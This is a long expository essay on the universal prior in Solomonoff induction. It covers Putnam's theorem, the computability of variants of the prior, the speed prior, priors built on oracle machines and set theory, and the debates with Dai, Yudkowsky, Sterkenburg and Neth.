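Suppose a player gains one point for each correct guess and loses one for each error. If F is the number of 0s in a string minus the number of 1s, the player who always guesses 0 scores F and the player who always guesses 1 scores −F, so the better of them scores |F|. A method that never finishes more than c points behind either player must score at least |F| − c on every string. Averaged over all strings of n bits, any method scores exactly zero, because after every beginning, half of the strings continue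 with 0 and half with 1. But |F| averages about 0.8√n, which is more than c for large enough n, so no such method exists.

For strings of 10,000 bits, the average of |F| is about 80. So for any method, there is a string of that length on which one of the two players finishes about 80 points ahead, or about 40 more correct guesses. We can then repeat the argument from the end of that string, with longer and longer continuations, to build an infinite sequence on which the lead eventually exceeds any given number.

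This proof doesn't depend on computability, so it also applies to a reasoner with a halting oracle. The winner is whichever of two stubborn reasoners happened to suit the sequence, not a wiser reasoner than M.

The method of multiplicative weights, which Christiano had in mind, gives a weaker guarantee. Every strategy starts with a weight. After each round, we take, say, 1% off the weight of each strategy that was wrong, and we make the next guess by picking a strategy at random in proportion to the weights. Our expected number of errors is then at most 1.01 times the errors of any given strategy, plus 100 ln(1/w), where w is that strategy's initial weight. If w is 2^(−20), the added term is about 1,386 errors. A smaller cut brings the factor closer to 1 but makes the added term larger.

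Marcus Hutter made the same distinction in his answer to Aram (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*. He wrote that if we assume nothing about the sequence, Bayesian mixtures still work for log loss, but other losses require other ways to combine the predictors. M also belongs to the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures that it dominates, a property that may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. *A math problem I’m trying to figure out now* reports that multiplicative weights over lower semicomputable strategies don't seem to give a lower semicomputable strategy.

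### A sure payoff of 1/2^100

Yudkowsky asked for a more natural case than a hostile superintelligence, and Dai offered another busy beaver game. The blocks again have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4) and so on. In each round, the player chooses between a sure payoff of 1/2^100 and a gamble that pays 1 if the next symbol is 0.

After the first few blocks, a human does best by taking the sure payoff every time. Someone who gambled throughout a block of BB(2^k) ones would win 1 at the end but give up sure payoffs totaling BB(2^k)/2^100, which is vastly more.

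An agent that maximises its expected payoff under M gambles whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2^(−100). According to Dai, this happens at positions with a short description in terms of the earlier blocks, such as the point where the current block is exactly twice as long as the last one. The real 0 comes at a position with no short description, so these gambles all fail, and the agent falls further and further behind the human.

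The shortfall is tiny, however. The agent loses a payoff of 2^(−100) on each failed gamble, which also adds at least 1.44 × 2^(−100) bits to M's log loss, because M assigned a probability above 2^(−100) to a symbol that didn't occur. The agent's total shortfall is therefore at most 0.69 times M's total log loss, which on this sequence grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The human's winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

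It isn't clear that the failures continue forever, either. A program that puts the next 0 at twice the previous length must also specify that this happens now and not after any of the k earlier blocks. That takes about log₂ k more bits, so M gives this mistake less and less probability as the failures accumulate. The probability might take an astronomical number of blocks to fall below 2^(−100), but Dai's argument doesn't rule out that it eventually does.

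Dai anticipated the complaint that the errors are too rare and proposed a sequence with shorter blocks. The length of each block is the smallest number that takes more than 100 bits to describe, given the earlier blocks. Fewer than 2^101 numbers have descriptions of 100 bits or less, so no block is longer than about 2^101.

This is another form of the hostile sequence, with the critical probability at about 2^(−100) instead of 1/2. Suppose an adversary placed a 0 exactly where M assigned it a probability of 2^(−100) or less. M's loss would stay within a constant of the loss of a biased coin with a 2^(−100) chance of a 0, and M's probabilities would approach the critical value. The agent would choose wrongly in every round, but each time it would see the two options as almost equally good.

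### Probabilities that nobody can calculate

The log-loss bound applies to people who state their probabilities as numbers. Dai objects that a person could state them in a notation that nobody can evaluate. Suppose someone believes the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101). BB(101) is larger than BB(100), so the expected payoff is above 1, and the person can prefer this gamble to a sure payoff of 1 without calculating either number.

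The bound still applies to this example, because BB(100) is a fixed whole number. A program that contains the table of the longest-running 100-state machine can calculate it, and the table takes at most 1,732 bits. M's loss therefore exceeds this person's by at most 1,732 bits plus a constant. An agent that used M would probably take the gamble too. After n ones, M gives 0 a probability of at least roughly 1/n², since a program can print n ones and then a 0, and BB(101) is far larger than n² for any n people could observe.

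A belief that covers infinitely many cases can be uncomputable. An example is the forecast "the i-th bit is 1 with probability 1 if program i halts, and with probability 0 if it doesn't." This one-line definition gives a consistent measure. On the first n bits of the halting sequence, its log loss is zero, while M's is about log₂ n. But to give odds on the i-th bit, the forecaster would have to find out whether program i halts, and anyone who could do that for every program would already have an oracle.

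Dai answers that choosing requires only comparing options. A person may be able to prove that one option has a higher expected payoff than another without calculating either one. In the game with the sure payoff, the human reasons from an uncomputable distribution and proves that always taking the sure payoff beats always gambling, but the human's decision procedure is still computable. Abram Demski, another participant in the thread, described such beliefs as incompletely specified, because the person's logic can prove only some of the facts about them.

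Dai later noted a similar idea in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. He also admitted that he had no theory of how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, which the choice depends on when a person can't prove that either option is better.

If these proofs lead to a computable strategy, a method that mixes strategies can include it. But M mixes predictions rather than strategies, so an agent using M may still choose differently from the person whose proofs it could simulate.

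### Bets and permanent choices

M has a different kind of guarantee in betting. In one of the games in *does solomonoff always win*, players bet on each bit at even odds and can't stake more than they have. A gambler can divide the starting money among all the computable strategies, in proportion to their weights. On every sequence, the part that follows a strategy with weight w is worth w times what the strategy would have had if it started with all the money, so the gambler's total is at least that much, which is dominance measured in money.

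A participant in the discussion extends the idea to any game in which total winnings can't fall below zero. The player picks one computable strategy at random at the start and follows it forever. If the player picks a strategy with probability w, the player's expected winnings are at least w times that strategy's winnings. The participant calls the theorem "stupid", and it is weak, because for a strategy picked with probability 2^(−20) it guarantees only about a millionth of that strategy's winnings.

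Even this guarantee disappears if players can lose points and an early choice is permanent. Suppose the player first chooses +1 or −1, and then the universe chooses +1 or −1. In every later round, the player receives the product of the two numbers. Whatever probabilities the player uses for the first choice, the universe can pick the number that makes the expected payoff zero or negative. Yet a person who happened to choose the same number as the universe would gain a point in every later round.

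| Measure of success | Can a method always stay close to every computable rival? |
|---|---|
| Log loss on successive symbols | Yes, within a constant number of bits. M does this. |
| Money from bets at even odds, without debt | Yes, within a constant factor. M does this. |
| Number of correct guesses | Not within a constant. A randomised method can keep the gap per round small. |
| Payoffs after a permanent choice | No |

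### Using the oracle to think

So far, no reasoner in these games has had an oracle. Dai asks what would happen if people could augment themselves with uncomputable physics and "start thinking uncomputable thoughts". Their predictions might then come from an uncomputable prior, which the log-loss bound doesn't necessarily cover.

Suppose the task is to predict 1,000 binary digits of Omega, and Bob has a private halting oracle. He can get each digit with one question, so he loses nothing. Alice doesn't see the oracle's answers, so she loses 1,000 bits, up to a constant. Her guarantee still holds, because it covers only computable predictors, and Bob with his oracle is not one.

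The result changes if the oracle's answers are also in Alice's data. Then some program in the mixture reads each digit from the latest answer, and Alice soon learns to do the same. A contributor to *does solomonoff always win* similarly points out that "if you have access to a halting oracle, ask it for Omega" is itself a computable instruction. When both players have the same information, as they should in a fair comparison, Bob's belief in the oracle gives him at most a constant advantage.

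But M only predicts what comes next from the data so far. It doesn't choose which data to collect. An agent built on M would have to choose the questions and decide whether the oracle was worth consulting, perhaps giving something up to do so, before it had seen how useful the answers were. The log-loss bound doesn't guarantee that it would decide well, as the game with the permanent choice shows. The 2011 discussion raises but doesn't settle the question of whether such an agent could exploit an oracle as well as a human could.

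### Matching computable rivals may not be enough

The defence compares M only with computable predictors. Alice keeps up with Bob on the orb's digits because neither can predict them. A prior that could represent Omega would lose far less on the same data. Bob also could not adopt Alice's method, since by Putnam's theorem no computable predictor has her guarantee.

Demski pointed out in reply to Yudkowsky that other uncomputable distributions dominate M, so they also match every computable predictor to within a constant. If this property is the reason to use M, it is equally a reason to use one of them. M's advantage is that a program can approximate it in the limit, which is not true of all the alternatives.

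The comparison also assumes that human reasoning is computable. Much of the evidence for this comes from physics, because the brain is a physical system and known physics seems to be computable. Someone who has just seen convincing evidence of a halting oracle has less reason to trust that inference, and the bound might not cover all of their reasoning.

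## Is it a defect that the prior itself cannot be computed?

No program can calculate the universal prior M's predictions or match their guarantees. Solomonoff accepted this uncomputability as necessary for finding every computable pattern. His critics reply that this benefit is lost in practice, because anyone who tries to use M has to substitute something computable.

### Putnam's theorem

In 1963 Hilary Putnam criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal system. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern. He proved that no method meets both conditions. His proof was somewhat involved, but there is a shorter one.

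For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2. The predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. We can therefore build the sequence by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding a bit to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program that contains the predictor can do this forever, so the sequence is computable. The predictor's log loss is at least one bit per symbol, however long the data run, while someone who knew the rule behind the sequence would have no loss.

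Simple predictors fail on simple sequences. Suppose each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. The sequence for a fair coin is then 0000… For Laplace's rule it is 010101…, and the rule gives the successive bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on.

The short proof has a small gap, because a program can calculate a computable probability to any desired precision but may never determine whether it is exactly 1/2. To fix this, we calculate each probability to within 0.01 and add the bit with the lower estimate. The predictor gives that bit a probability of at most 0.51, so it still never learns the sequence.

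The theorem also implies that every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. The sequence is built so that the prior assigns each bit a probability of at most 0.51 given the bits before it, and the product of these probabilities goes to zero.

M escapes only because it is uncomputable, which makes the sequence that an adversary would build against it uncomputable as well.

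### An attempt to get round the theorem

A mixture of all the computable measures would meet Putnam's first condition, but Solomonoff, who considered this mixture in 1964, noted that it isn't computable. The framework that Levin later made precise relaxes the second condition, computability, by replacing computable measures with lower semicomputable semimeasures. The mixture of all of these, M, dominates every member of the class and also belongs to it, whereas no computable measure dominates all computable measures.

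Sterkenburg argues that being able to approximate M(x) from below is not enough to defend M as a predictor, because no program can approximate all of M's predictions in the same way. Leike and Hutter first proved that no such program exists, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof.

Putnam's construction needs a change here because an approximation from below can show that a probability is above 1/2, but never that it is at most 1/2. Sterkenburg therefore builds a sequence that depends only on finding probabilities above 1/2.

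No program can approximate M's predictions from below. Suppose one could. An endless run of ones is computable, so M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 as the run gets longer. We run the approximation on 1, 11, 111 and so on in parallel until we find a string after which another 1 has a probability above 1/2, and we append a 0 to that string. Then we add ones again until we find the next such string, and append a 0 to it too. We always find one, because any finite string followed by endless ones is computable. Repeating these steps gives a computable sequence on which M assigns the actual bit a probability below 1/2 infinitely often. This contradicts the fact that M's predictions converge to the truth on every computable sequence.

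M's predictions are limit-computable, so we might relax the condition again and accept every limit-computable predictor as a possible method. A universal method would then have to learn every limit-computable sequence, which no limit-computable predictor can do. With a halting oracle, we could calculate such a predictor's probabilities to any precision and repeat Putnam's original construction to produce a limit-computable sequence that the predictor never learns. Sterkenburg notes that the two constructions together rule out a universal method at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how many layers of halting oracle they require.

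### How uncomputable is each version?

Earlier sections described two versions of M that deal with its leak. One rescales M at each step, and the other, M∞, counts only output that never ends. Leike and Hutter call M∞ the measure mixture. They prove the following results in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next bit |
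|---|---|---|
| M | Lower semicomputable | Limit-computable |
| M, rescaled at each step | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| M∞ | Not limit-computable, but a program with a halting oracle can approximate it from above | Not limit-computable, but limit-computable for a program with a halting oracle |

The paper shows that the results in the first two rows are the best possible. It proves the negative results about M∞ for certain universal machines, but not for all of them.

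M∞ is harder than M. A program counts towards M(x) as soon as it prints x, but it counts towards M∞(x) only if it also never stops printing. We can't confirm or refute that by running the program, because it may stop or resume printing at any later time.

Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof by designing a universal machine with a special program for each n. For example, the special program can test program n on all possible inputs. It first prints n + 1 ones and a zero, then runs program n on each input in turn, printing another zero each time a run halts. It prints forever exactly when program n halts on every input.

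The rest of the machine treats 0s and 1s symmetrically, so M∞ gives "n + 1 ones and a zero" the same probability as "n + 1 zeros and a one" unless the special program prints forever, which adds 2^(−n−2) to the first. If M∞ were limit-computable, a program could therefore determine in the limit which programs halt on every input. No program can do this, so M∞ is not limit-computable.

The ranking matters because of a test that Leike and Hutter (2017) propose for any theoretical ideal in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. They hold that an ideal is useless unless an ordinary computer can approximate it, so it must be at least limit-computable. A limit-computable function has an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop at any point for a provisional answer. M is limit-computable, but M∞ is not.

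AIXI, an agent that chooses its actions by using a version of M to predict their rewards, fails too, because two actions may have exactly the same expected reward and such a tie is hard to establish. The agent passes if it only has to choose an action whose value is within some fixed margin of the best.

### Solomonoff's defence

Late in his life, Solomonoff wrote in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* that "incomputability is the only way we can achieve completeness." By completeness he meant that M finds any describable regularity from relatively little data. He used his own version of Putnam's construction to show that every computable method is incomplete. In *Algorithmic Probability* (2009), he calls incomputability desirable because only an uncomputable method can assure us that enough searching will eventually make our errors as small as possible.

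Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi also use M, but in *Algorithmic probability* (2007) they call its incomputability the "main drawback" and say that in practice we can only approximate it.

Putnam's theorem supports Solomonoff's claim that completeness requires incomputability. But incomputability may still be a drawback, even if it is unavoidable. The defence of M depends on whether approximations to it share enough of its advantages.

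Solomonoff defended the use of approximations to the universal prior M with two comparisons. The first was with the square root of 2, which no fraction equals, though we use fractions that come close. He admitted that this comparison is imperfect, because we can calculate how far a fraction is from the square root of 2, but we can't calculate a useful limit on the error of an approximation to M. The second was with finding the shortest route through a large number of cities. We may never know how far our best route is from the shortest one, but we can always tell which of two routes is shorter. Similarly, he wrote, we always know which of two approximations to M is better, and by how much.

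This is true of M(x), since the larger of two approximations from below is always closer, but it isn't true of predictions. Suppose only three programs fit the data so far. Programs A and B each have a weight of 1/8, and program C has a weight of 1/2 but runs slowly, so we find it last. A and C print a 1 next, while B prints a 0.

| Programs found | Total weight | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
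| A | 1/8 | 1 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | 3/4 | 0.83 |

Solomonoff wanted a search to find models with as much total weight as possible, and the total rises at each step. But the second estimate is further from the final answer than the first, and no one can tell this from the calculation until the search finds C.

Solomonoff answered that practical work doesn't require knowing how far a model is from M. We can estimate future errors by cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back during fitting. We can also compare models by adding the length of each model's program to its log loss on the data. But cross-validation works equally well for models that have nothing to do with M, so a good result supports the particular model and is little evidence about M.

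### When to stop approximating

To make a prediction with M, someone has to stop the approximation at some point and use the current value. Sterkenburg asks how they decide when to stop. If they follow a computable rule, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's theorem applies to it. If their decisions are uncomputable, then the claim that ordinary computation is enough to use M is false. He therefore doubts that M is a prediction method in the sense Putnam's conditions require.

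Sterkenburg also questions whether M is worth its complications once we accept an uncomputable method. The mixture of all computable measures would then be a simpler choice. It converges on every computable source and is a proper probability measure, with no leak. Some writers interpret M's leak as the chance that the data will end, but Sterkenburg replies that we could encode this possibility in the data.

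Defenders often describe M as a "gold standard", an ideal that real methods can approach but never reach. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal machine and time limit. We can design the machine so that it runs only that predictor within the limit. So the advice to approximate M is no reason to choose one practical method over another unless we can give a reason to prefer a particular machine.

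The objection is strong against M as a guide to choosing a method, but a computable approximation can keep M's guarantee against every method it includes. The proof of dominance works for any mixture, including a finite one. If we give equal weight to 1,000 computable predictors that never fail to answer, the mixture is computable, and its total log loss exceeds that of the best of them by at most about 10 bits. Adding another thousand predictors raises this bound by one bit. However, Putnam's theorem implies that no computable approximation can include every computable method.

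### Neth's dilemma

M depends on the choice of universal machine. The shortest program that fits ten 0s may print 0s forever on one machine, while on another it may print ten 0s followed by endless 1s. Two versions of M can therefore assign very different probabilities to the eleventh bit being 0.

The usual reply is that the disagreement fades. Any two versions of M dominate each other, so they give probability zero to the same sets of sequences. By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, their predictions then converge, except on a set of sequences with probability zero. The data streams that encode the halting sequence form such a set, so the theorem does not guarantee that the two versions' predictions of a halting oracle's answers will converge. Dominance still keeps their total losses within a constant of each other.

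Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that a defender can't give both this reply and the reply that we can approximate M. The approximations people use are computable, and Neth argues that they should be proper probability measures, since someone whose probabilities don't add up will accept bets that guarantee a loss. By Putnam's theorem, each such approximation assigns probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may exclude different sequences, and then the convergence theorem doesn't apply to them.

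One prior might be a fair coin, while another gives a weight of 1/2 to the fair coin and 1/2 to the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After ten 0s, the second prior gives a probability of 0.999 to all later bits being 0, while the first still gives it zero. If the 0s continue, the second probability approaches 1 and the first stays at zero. The second prior gave this outcome a probability of 1/2 at the start, so someone who held it should have expected a good chance of permanent disagreement. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another excludes, it also gives positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

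If we required all acceptable approximations to give probability zero to the same sets, they would converge. But they would also all exclude some of the same computable sequences in advance, and M was meant to avoid such assumptions. So the defender can get a computable prior that people can use only by giving up universal convergence.

One possible answer is that a person's real probabilities are M's, and the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if a person could have M as their prior. But a physical reasoner can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it isn't clear what would make M the person's prior rather than some other function with the same approximations so far.

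Neth's argument weakens the claim that M is objective more than the case for using approximations of M. A mixture of many computable predictors still satisfies the log-loss bound relative to each of them. But the choice of predictors reflects the user's own assumptions about the world, which Neth points out is not a problem for Bayesians who already regard priors as partly personal.

### The speed prior

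Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2002 speed prior is a computable substitute for M. It penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long.

As in the definition of M, a universal machine reads coin flips as its input, but now it has a random time limit. Before it starts, we toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, the limit is 2^i steps, and we halve the limit every time the machine reads an input bit.

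The coin flips spell out a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). By then the machine has halved its limit ℓ times, so if the program needs t steps to print x, the original limit must be at least 2^ℓ · t. The chance of that is at least 2^(−ℓ)/t. The program therefore adds at least 2^(−2ℓ)/t to the probability of x, and never more than twice that. If it took twice as long to print x, it would add about half as much, whereas M would give it the same weight however long it took.

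The time limit makes the speed prior computable. The chance that the original limit is more than 2^k steps is 2^(−k). If we ignore those cases, we need to check only finitely many runs, each ending within 2^k steps, and the error is at most 2^(−k). So we can calculate the speed prior, unlike M, to any precision with a known bound on the error, although each extra bit of precision doubles the longest run we have to check.

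In exchange, we get a weaker guarantee. From the weight of a single program, the speed prior's total log loss on x is at most

2ℓ + log₂ t.

M loses at most ℓ bits on data from an ℓ-bit program. Suppose a 100-bit program prints a million bits, so that M loses at most 100. If the program takes n² steps to print n bits, the speed prior loses at most 240 bits. If it takes 2^n steps, the speed prior's bound is 1,000,200 bits, which is no better than the million bits lost by assigning each bit a probability of 1/2.

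The same formula shows which patterns the speed prior misses. Once we rescale the prior to remove its leak, which can only lower its loss, it is a computable predictor. Putnam's construction then gives a computable sequence on which it loses about one bit per symbol. This requires log₂ t to grow about as fast as n, so any program that prints the sequence must take roughly 2^n steps to print n bits. A person who expects data only from processes that an ordinary computer could imitate in reasonable time gives up little by ignoring such patterns, but this argument does not cover a halting oracle's answers.

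### Do the two complaints pull against each other?

Dai objects that M leaves out halting oracles, and others object that nobody can compute M. Replacing M with a computable prior, such as the speed prior, would answer the second objection but strengthen the first. As explained earlier, M can predict halting answers far better than any computable predictor if the list of programs is compact enough. Much of the defence of M against Dai rests on this advantage, which any computable substitute would lose.

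Requiring a computable prior also conflicts with the principle behind Dai's complaint, that a prior shouldn't give probability zero to a hypothesis that people can state precisely and take seriously. For any computable prior, "the next bit will always be the one this prior considers less likely" is a precise hypothesis, and we should take it seriously if an opponent has a copy of our program. If a fixed rule settles ties, the prior gives this hypothesis probability zero. So anyone who insists on computability must accept that the prior excludes some computable worlds, and has little basis for objecting that M excludes uncomputable ones.

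Giving an uncomputable hypothesis positive probability need not make the prior much harder to compute. Suppose we add the oracle hypothesis to M with a weight of 2^(−50), as before. The new prior is no longer lower semicomputable, but its predictions are still limit-computable, so it passes Leike and Hutter's test.

The sequences that a machine with a halting oracle could print are exactly the limit-computable sequences, and no limit-computable predictor learns all of them. A prior that did would therefore be harder to compute than Solomonoff's. It would not be limit-computable, so even an anytime algorithm, whose successive outputs converge to the prior's predictions, would need a halting oracle.

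If halting oracles existed and people could use them, M's own incomputability would matter less. A program can approximate M(x) from below, just as it can Omega, so people could calculate either number by asking a halting oracle yes-or-no questions. Twenty questions determine M(x) to within a millionth, and further questions give M's predictions to any precision. The aliens' box in Dai's story, if it were genuine, would therefore let people calculate the prior that gives it probability zero. But Putnam's theorem would then apply one level up, so any predictor computable with the box would fail on some sequence that is also computable with the box.

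## Does a more powerful machine or language remove the exclusion?

We can repair the universal prior M by building the same kind of prior on machines with a halting oracle. The new prior gives the halting sequence positive probability but still excludes more powerful devices. Using the language of set theory instead of machines moves the exclusion much further up but doesn't remove it. Wei Dai took this as a sign that induction might be impossible to formalise, but the mathematics supports a narrower conclusion.

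### Programs that can ask an oracle

Let M₁(x) be the probability that a universal machine with access to a halting oracle prints output beginning with x when its input is coin flips. Some of its programs never query the oracle, so M₁ dominates M. A short program can query the oracle about whether each program halts, in order, and print the answers, so M₁ gives the halting sequence positive probability.

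Programs that use the oracle may also run forever, and no oracle program can determine which ones do. The earlier proof that no program solves the halting problem still works if every program in it can consult the oracle.

The halting answers for oracle programs form a second-level halting sequence, and M₁ gives it probability zero. The proof that M gives positive probability only to computable sequences searches for the next bit by approximating M from below, and an oracle program can do the same with M₁. M₁ therefore gives positive probability only to sequences that an oracle program can print, and the second-level halting sequence isn't one of them.

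When Dai first raised his objection, he wrote that a prior based on oracle machines "just moves the problem up to a higher level". We could build M₂ on machines that can solve the second-level halting problem, then M₃, and so on. We could even mix all of these priors, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The mixture gives positive probability to the halting sequence of every finite level, but zero probability to a single sequence that interleaves the answers from all of them. No level's machines can print that sequence, because they could then solve their own halting problem.

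Every prior excludes some sequences, however we construct it. A prior can give positive probability to only countably many sequences, so we can interleave all of those into one sequence Y. Programs that can consult Y can print each of those sequences, but none of them can solve the halting problem for programs that can consult Y. The sequence of answers to that halting problem therefore has probability zero.

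### Machines that revise their output

Another way to extend M is to let programs change bits they have already printed. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber imagines a universe with simple laws and some apparently random events. The n-th such event is 1 exactly when the n-th program halts. No ordinary program can print this universe's history, because it can't change a bit after printing it. A program that can revise its output prints a 0 for each event and changes it to a 1 if the corresponding program halts.

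Schmidhuber's most general machines may change any bit of their output at any time. He calls a sequence formally describable if some program prints it so that each bit eventually stops changing. Chernov and Schmidhuber note that programs can compute in the limit exactly what they can compute with a halting oracle, although the shortest descriptions on the two kinds of machine may differ in length.

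Some programs on these general machines never stop changing their output. Schmidhuber proves that no program can determine, even in the limit, which ones do this. His proof follows Turing's proof for the halting problem, with "settles" in place of "halts". He concludes that the prior based on these machines isn't even limit-computable.

He also considers more restricted machines, which can replace their output only with something later in dictionary order, so every bit eventually settles. Changing a 0 to a 1 moves the output later in that order, so these machines can still produce the halting sequence. They can also produce the digits of Chaitin's Omega, because a program's running total for Omega never decreases.

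Let E(x) be the probability that a universal machine of this kind, given random input, produces a final output that begins with x. A program can approximate from below the total probability of all outputs from x onwards in dictionary order. E(x) is the difference between two such totals, or a single total if x contains only 1s, so it is limit-computable. E gives the halting sequence positive probability, and its predictions are no harder to compute than M's in the sense that both are limit-computable.

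But E's treatment of a halting oracle depends on how the oracle writes its answers. If the oracle prints 1 for a program that runs forever and 0 for one that halts, the machine would have to change a 1 to a 0 whenever it wrongly guessed that a program runs forever, which moves the output earlier in lexicographic order.

No other method works either. Suppose E gave some infinite sequence X a positive probability. Let q be a fraction larger than the total probability of all outputs after X in dictionary order, but smaller than that total plus X's own probability. A program can list every finite string for which the total probability from that string onwards exceeds q. This list contains every string before X and none after it, so a program can approach X from below. A program can also approach the box's complete output from above, by starting with all 1s and changing them to 0s. If E gave that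 output positive probability, a program could approach it from both sides and so compute it, which is impossible. E therefore gives it probability zero, even though the same output with the 0s and 1s swapped would have positive probability.

The next table gives each prior's log loss on the first million symbols of four sequences, leaving out constants. In the last row, "second-level Omega" is the probability that a random oracle program halts. Even programs that use the oracle can't compress its digits.

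| Sequence | M | E | M₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting sequence | at most 29 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Halting sequence with 0s and 1s swapped | at most 29 bits | at most 29 bits | 0 bits |
| Omega | 1,000,000 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Second-level Omega | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The more powerful priors predict the halting sequence only slightly better than M, which already predicts it well, but they predict Omega much better. Schmidhuber doubts that these gains matter for physics. He writes that if a pattern like Omega's lay behind the apparent randomness in our universe, we might have no effective way to detect it. He argues that the speed prior, which favours fast programs as well as short ones, may be the most plausible choice.

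### Which classes contain a dominating prior?

M belongs to the class of lower semicomputable semimeasures and dominates every member of it. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) investigates which other classes contain a member that dominates all the others. The next table gives its main results.

| Type of prior | Can one dominate all computable measures? | All lower semicomputable semimeasures? | All limit-computable measures? |
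|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | No | No | No |
| Lower semicomputable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit-computable | Yes | Yes | No |

Every "no" in the table comes from the same construction, which Hutter explains in its simplest form for priors on whole numbers. The numbers are divided into blocks, with 1 in the first, 2 and 3 in the second, 4 to 7 in the third, and 2^(n−1) numbers in the n-th. For any prior P, each block has a number to which P gives the lowest probability, and in the n-th block this probability is at most 1/2^(n−1). Another prior, Q, gives that number a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)) and gives the other numbers in the block zero. Q's probabilities add up to 1. In the 30th block, Q gives the chosen number a probability of 1/930, while P gives it at most 1 in 537 million. The ratio of Q's probability to P's grows without limit, so P doesn't dominate Q.

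A program that can compute P can also compute Q, with some care over near-ties, so no computable prior dominates all the computable ones. With a halting oracle, a program can compute any limit-computable P to any precision, and therefore Q as well. Q is then also limit-computable, so no limit-computable prior dominates all the limit-computable ones.

The construction doesn't work within the lower semicomputable class. If a program only approximates P from below, the number that seems least probable in a block may change as the estimates rise. Q's probability for the old number would then have to fall, but an approximation from below can only increase. A program can also list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, so a weighted sum of them stays in the class. These two facts make the class a natural choice for the prior's hypotheses.

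No limit-computable prior dominates every other limit-computable prior. For any limit-computable prior P, there is another, Q, that P does not dominate. An equal mixture of P and Q is also limit-computable, and it dominates Q and everything that P dominates. The same construction can then be repeated on the mixture, so Hutter concludes that there is no largest class that a limit-computable semimeasure can dominate.

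M's class is not the only natural stopping place, though. Schmidhuber's prior E and M₁ each dominate a larger class to which they also belong, apart from a constant factor. M differs from both in that a program can approximate it from below without an oracle. Hutter adds that prediction depends on how computable the mixture is, not on whether it belongs to the class it covers.

### A prior based on set theory

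Dai proposed skipping all the levels of machines. His set-theoretic universal measure weights an object by its descriptions in a formal language for set theory, in which mathematicians can define almost everything they study. If the alphabet has n symbols, a description of length l adds n^(−l) to the object's weight. With 16 symbols, for example, a 25-symbol description adds 16^(−25), or 2^(−100). The weights add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of another, which we can ensure by ending each one with a full stop.

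The halting sequence has a fairly short description in this language. So do the halting sequences for higher levels of machines and the sequence that interleaves them. They all get positive weight without having to be computable.

But we lose any general method for calculating the weights. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked about the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. Dai answered that the description should count towards whichever number is correct, even if we can't tell which. He compared this to whether P equals NP, an open question that people may have to act on without an answer. A program can at least approach M's predictions by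 running for longer and longer, but we don't know of any procedure that would approach the right weight here.

Dai soon found that his measure excludes a device that could decide whether any statement of set theory is true. The device's answers have no finite description in the language of set theory, so the measure gives it a weight of zero, even though we might think such a device is very unlikely but not impossible.

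### Tarski's theorem

This example relies on Alfred Tarski's theorem that if a language can express basic arithmetic, no formula of the language picks out exactly its true sentences. Suppose that some formula T did. Kurt Gödel's method lets us construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "T does not hold of L". If L is true, then T does not hold of it, so L is not true. If L is false, then T holds of it, so L is true. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such formula.

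We can number the sentences of the language and form the sequence whose i-th bit is 1 exactly when the i-th sentence is true. A description of this sequence in the same language would give us the formula T. The language therefore cannot describe the sequence, and a prior that gives weight only to sequences the language can describe gives this one zero.

We can't avoid this by letting descriptions specify random sources too. For any positive fraction, a random source gives only finitely many sequences a probability above that fraction. We could therefore describe any sequence with positive probability by naming the source, a fraction below the sequence's probability, and the sequence's place in dictionary order among those above the fraction.

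A richer language can define truth for the original one, but not for itself. Logicians call the resulting series of languages the Tarski hierarchy. Dai's argument applies to a prior built on any language in the hierarchy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that the device might be inconceivable, in which case zero would be the right probability. Suppose the device is part of the universe and correctly answers every question about the universe. We could ask, "Will you answer no to this question?" Either answer would be wrong, so no such device can exist.

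Dai answered that his device only has to judge the sentences of a particular logic. If the device exists, that logic can't fully describe the universe that contains it, so the device doesn't have to answer Yudkowsky's question. This seems right, and a halting oracle is consistent for a similar reason, since it judges ordinary programs and isn't one itself.

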